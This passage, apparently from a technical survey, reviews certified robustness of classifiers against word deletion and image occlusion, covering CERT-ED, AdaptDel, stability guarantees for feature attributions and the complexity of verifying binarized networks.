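| Spam | 228 | 90% | 98.02 | 97.81 | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.16 | 98.28 | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 95% | 94.22 | 92.07 | 8 | 13 |

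For spam and unreliable news, the median text reaches the limit that the deletion rate sets. Film reviews lose the most accuracy, and Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because a single "not" can decide the label. CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK on the four collections of longer texts, and about three times as fast. Each text still takes 5,000 runs of the classifier, 1,000 to choose the answer and 4,000 to certify it.

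Removal alone is again easier to certify. If the original text is known and the adversary can only delete words from it, Huang and colleagues' analysis gives a radius of log_p(1 − g), which is 23 for the 96% to 4% vote instead of 5. Random deletion removes any given 23 words together in 8.9% of the shortened texts. Only 4% of all votes were wrong, so even if every wrong vote fell among these texts, the right answer would keep a majority. The formula for deletions in Huang and colleagues' table gives only 6 because it applies to a text that may already have lost words, and it must guarantee that every possible original would get the same answer.

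Text-CRS, an earlier method, is also described as covering insertions, deletions and substitutions, but its proofs concern changes to the vectors that represent the words. Huang and colleagues, a competing group, calculate that its certified radius, measured in edit distance, is zero for any text longer than two words. Their result doesn't make the proofs wrong for changes to the vectors.

A fixed deletion rate suits some texts better than others. Deleting 90% of the words leaves about four words of an average news item in the table but 38 of a satirical article. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore varies the rate with the length of the text. This complicates the proof because inserting or deleting a word changes the length, and so changes the deletion rate for every word. The paper calculates the worst case from the vote share, the lengths of the two texts and the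 number of words they share in the same order, then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to the radius.

Across four tasks, AdaptDel lost little or no accuracy on intact texts and increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the CERT-ED results, each additional edit in the certified radius multiplies the number of texts covered by roughly a million to ten million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits.

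### Stability of selected evidence

A certificate against every removal requires a classifier to keep its answer even when the removed parts contained all the evidence, while another kind of certificate leaves selected evidence in place. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, start from an explanation that marks some parts of an input as the reason for the answer, such as the quarter of the patches with the highest importance scores. In one example, a vision transformer recognized a goldfish from the marked patches alone but answered "axolotl" when one more square of the image was revealed.

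They define two guarantees with a radius r:

- Incremental stability means that the answer based on the marked parts stays the same when any set of up to r other parts is added.
- Decremental stability means that the answer for the full input stays the same when any set of up to r unmarked parts is removed.

Decremental stability guarantees that a classifier's prediction stays the same under adversarial removal that leaves the marked evidence intact. If the marked parts are enough to determine the label, removing other parts should not change the prediction.

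To prove either kind, Xue and colleagues average the classifier's class probabilities over random masks that keep each part with probability λ. Adding or removing one part affects only the share λ of the masks, so each averaged probability can change by at most λ. If the top two classes differ by a gap G, the radius is

r = G / (2λ),

rounded down. G is measured on the marked parts for incremental stability and on the full input for decremental stability. Since G is at most 1, keeping a quarter of the parts certifies a radius of 2 at most. As with randomized ablation, the guarantee covers the averaged classifier, and stronger masking tends to reduce accuracy.

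Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, call incremental stability "hard" and add a "soft" version. Its stability rate is the share of all additions of up to r parts that leave the answer unchanged. Random sampling is enough to estimate this rate, and it works on the original classifier without averaging. 18,445 samples are enough to estimate the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If 299 random additions in a row leave the answer unchanged, then with 95% confidence, at most 1% of all additions change it.

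Such an unbroken run does not prove hard stability, although Jin and colleagues present it as a certificate of it. In their image experiments, explanations mark 49 of 196 patches, leaving 147 unmarked. There are 529,544 ways to add up to three of these, so a 1% failure rate still allows more than 5,000 harmful sets. If exactly one set is harmful, the stability rate is 99.9998%, and 299 samples will miss that set 99.94% of the time. Ruling out even one harmful set by random sampling with 95% confidence would take about 1.6 million samples, three times as many as trying each set once.

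The rate can be high even if adding one particular patch always changes the answer. Each patch appears in 10,732 of the 529,544 sets, or about 2%. If the answer changed whenever that patch was added and never otherwise, the rate would still be about 98%.

The radius also means something different for random additions. A set drawn at random from all sets of up to 100 patches usually contains about 73 patches, because far more sets have about that many than have fewer or more. A high rate at radius 100 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of adding only a few patches.

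Soft stability is still a useful measure. In image tests, explanations by LIME and SHAP, two common importance methods, had higher stability rates than gradient-based ones, and all the methods beat a random choice of patches. For RoBERTa, the differences were smaller. Jin and colleagues also found that averaging over masks that keep at least half of the parts generally raised the rate with little loss of accuracy. They report stronger certificates than Xue and colleagues' method gives, but their certificates cover most additions, while those of Xue and colleagues cover all of them.

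### How hard exact verification is

Smoothing gives quick proofs partly because it only provides a lower bound on how much removal a classifier can withstand. An exact check has to decide whether any allowed occlusion changes the classifier's answer. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) study whether occluding a rectangular window of a given size somewhere in the image can change the answer of a network whose hidden neurons output only +1 or −1.

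In uniform occlusion, all the pixels in the window take the same shade c, which may be any real number. For a fixed window position, the input to each neuron in the first hidden layer has the form ac + b, so the neuron switches at most once as c increases. Later layers receive only these neurons' outputs, so the network's output can change only where one of these neurons switches. In one example, two neurons have inputs 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, so they switch at −1 and −1.5. Testing one shade in each of the three resulting intervals determines the network's output for every shade.

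A network with N neurons in its first hidden layer thus needs at most N + 1 tests per window position, and Goyal and Dutta conclude that the whole check takes polynomial time. A 7 by 7 window on a 28 by 28 digit, with 500 neurons, requires at most 484 × 501 = 242,484 runs. The result matters less in practice than it may seem, because an ordinary greyscale image has only 256 shades, and trying them all takes 123,904 runs and works for any network.

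In non-uniform occlusion, each pixel in the window can take its own value, and the problem is NP-complete. Goyal and Dutta prove this by turning a logical formula into a network, with one pixel for each variable. Their window covers the entire image, so the proof as written is more about choosing a new image than hiding part of one. The result extends to partial occlusion, because adding pixels that the network ignores makes the window a small part of a larger image. But the window has to grow with the formula, so the result doesn't cover windows of a fixed size. For example, a 2 by 2 greyscale window has about 4.3 billion possible fillings, however large the network is.

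Checking the removal of one window with a known fill is easier than either problem, because it takes only one run of the classifier per position, as in McCoyd and colleagues' search.
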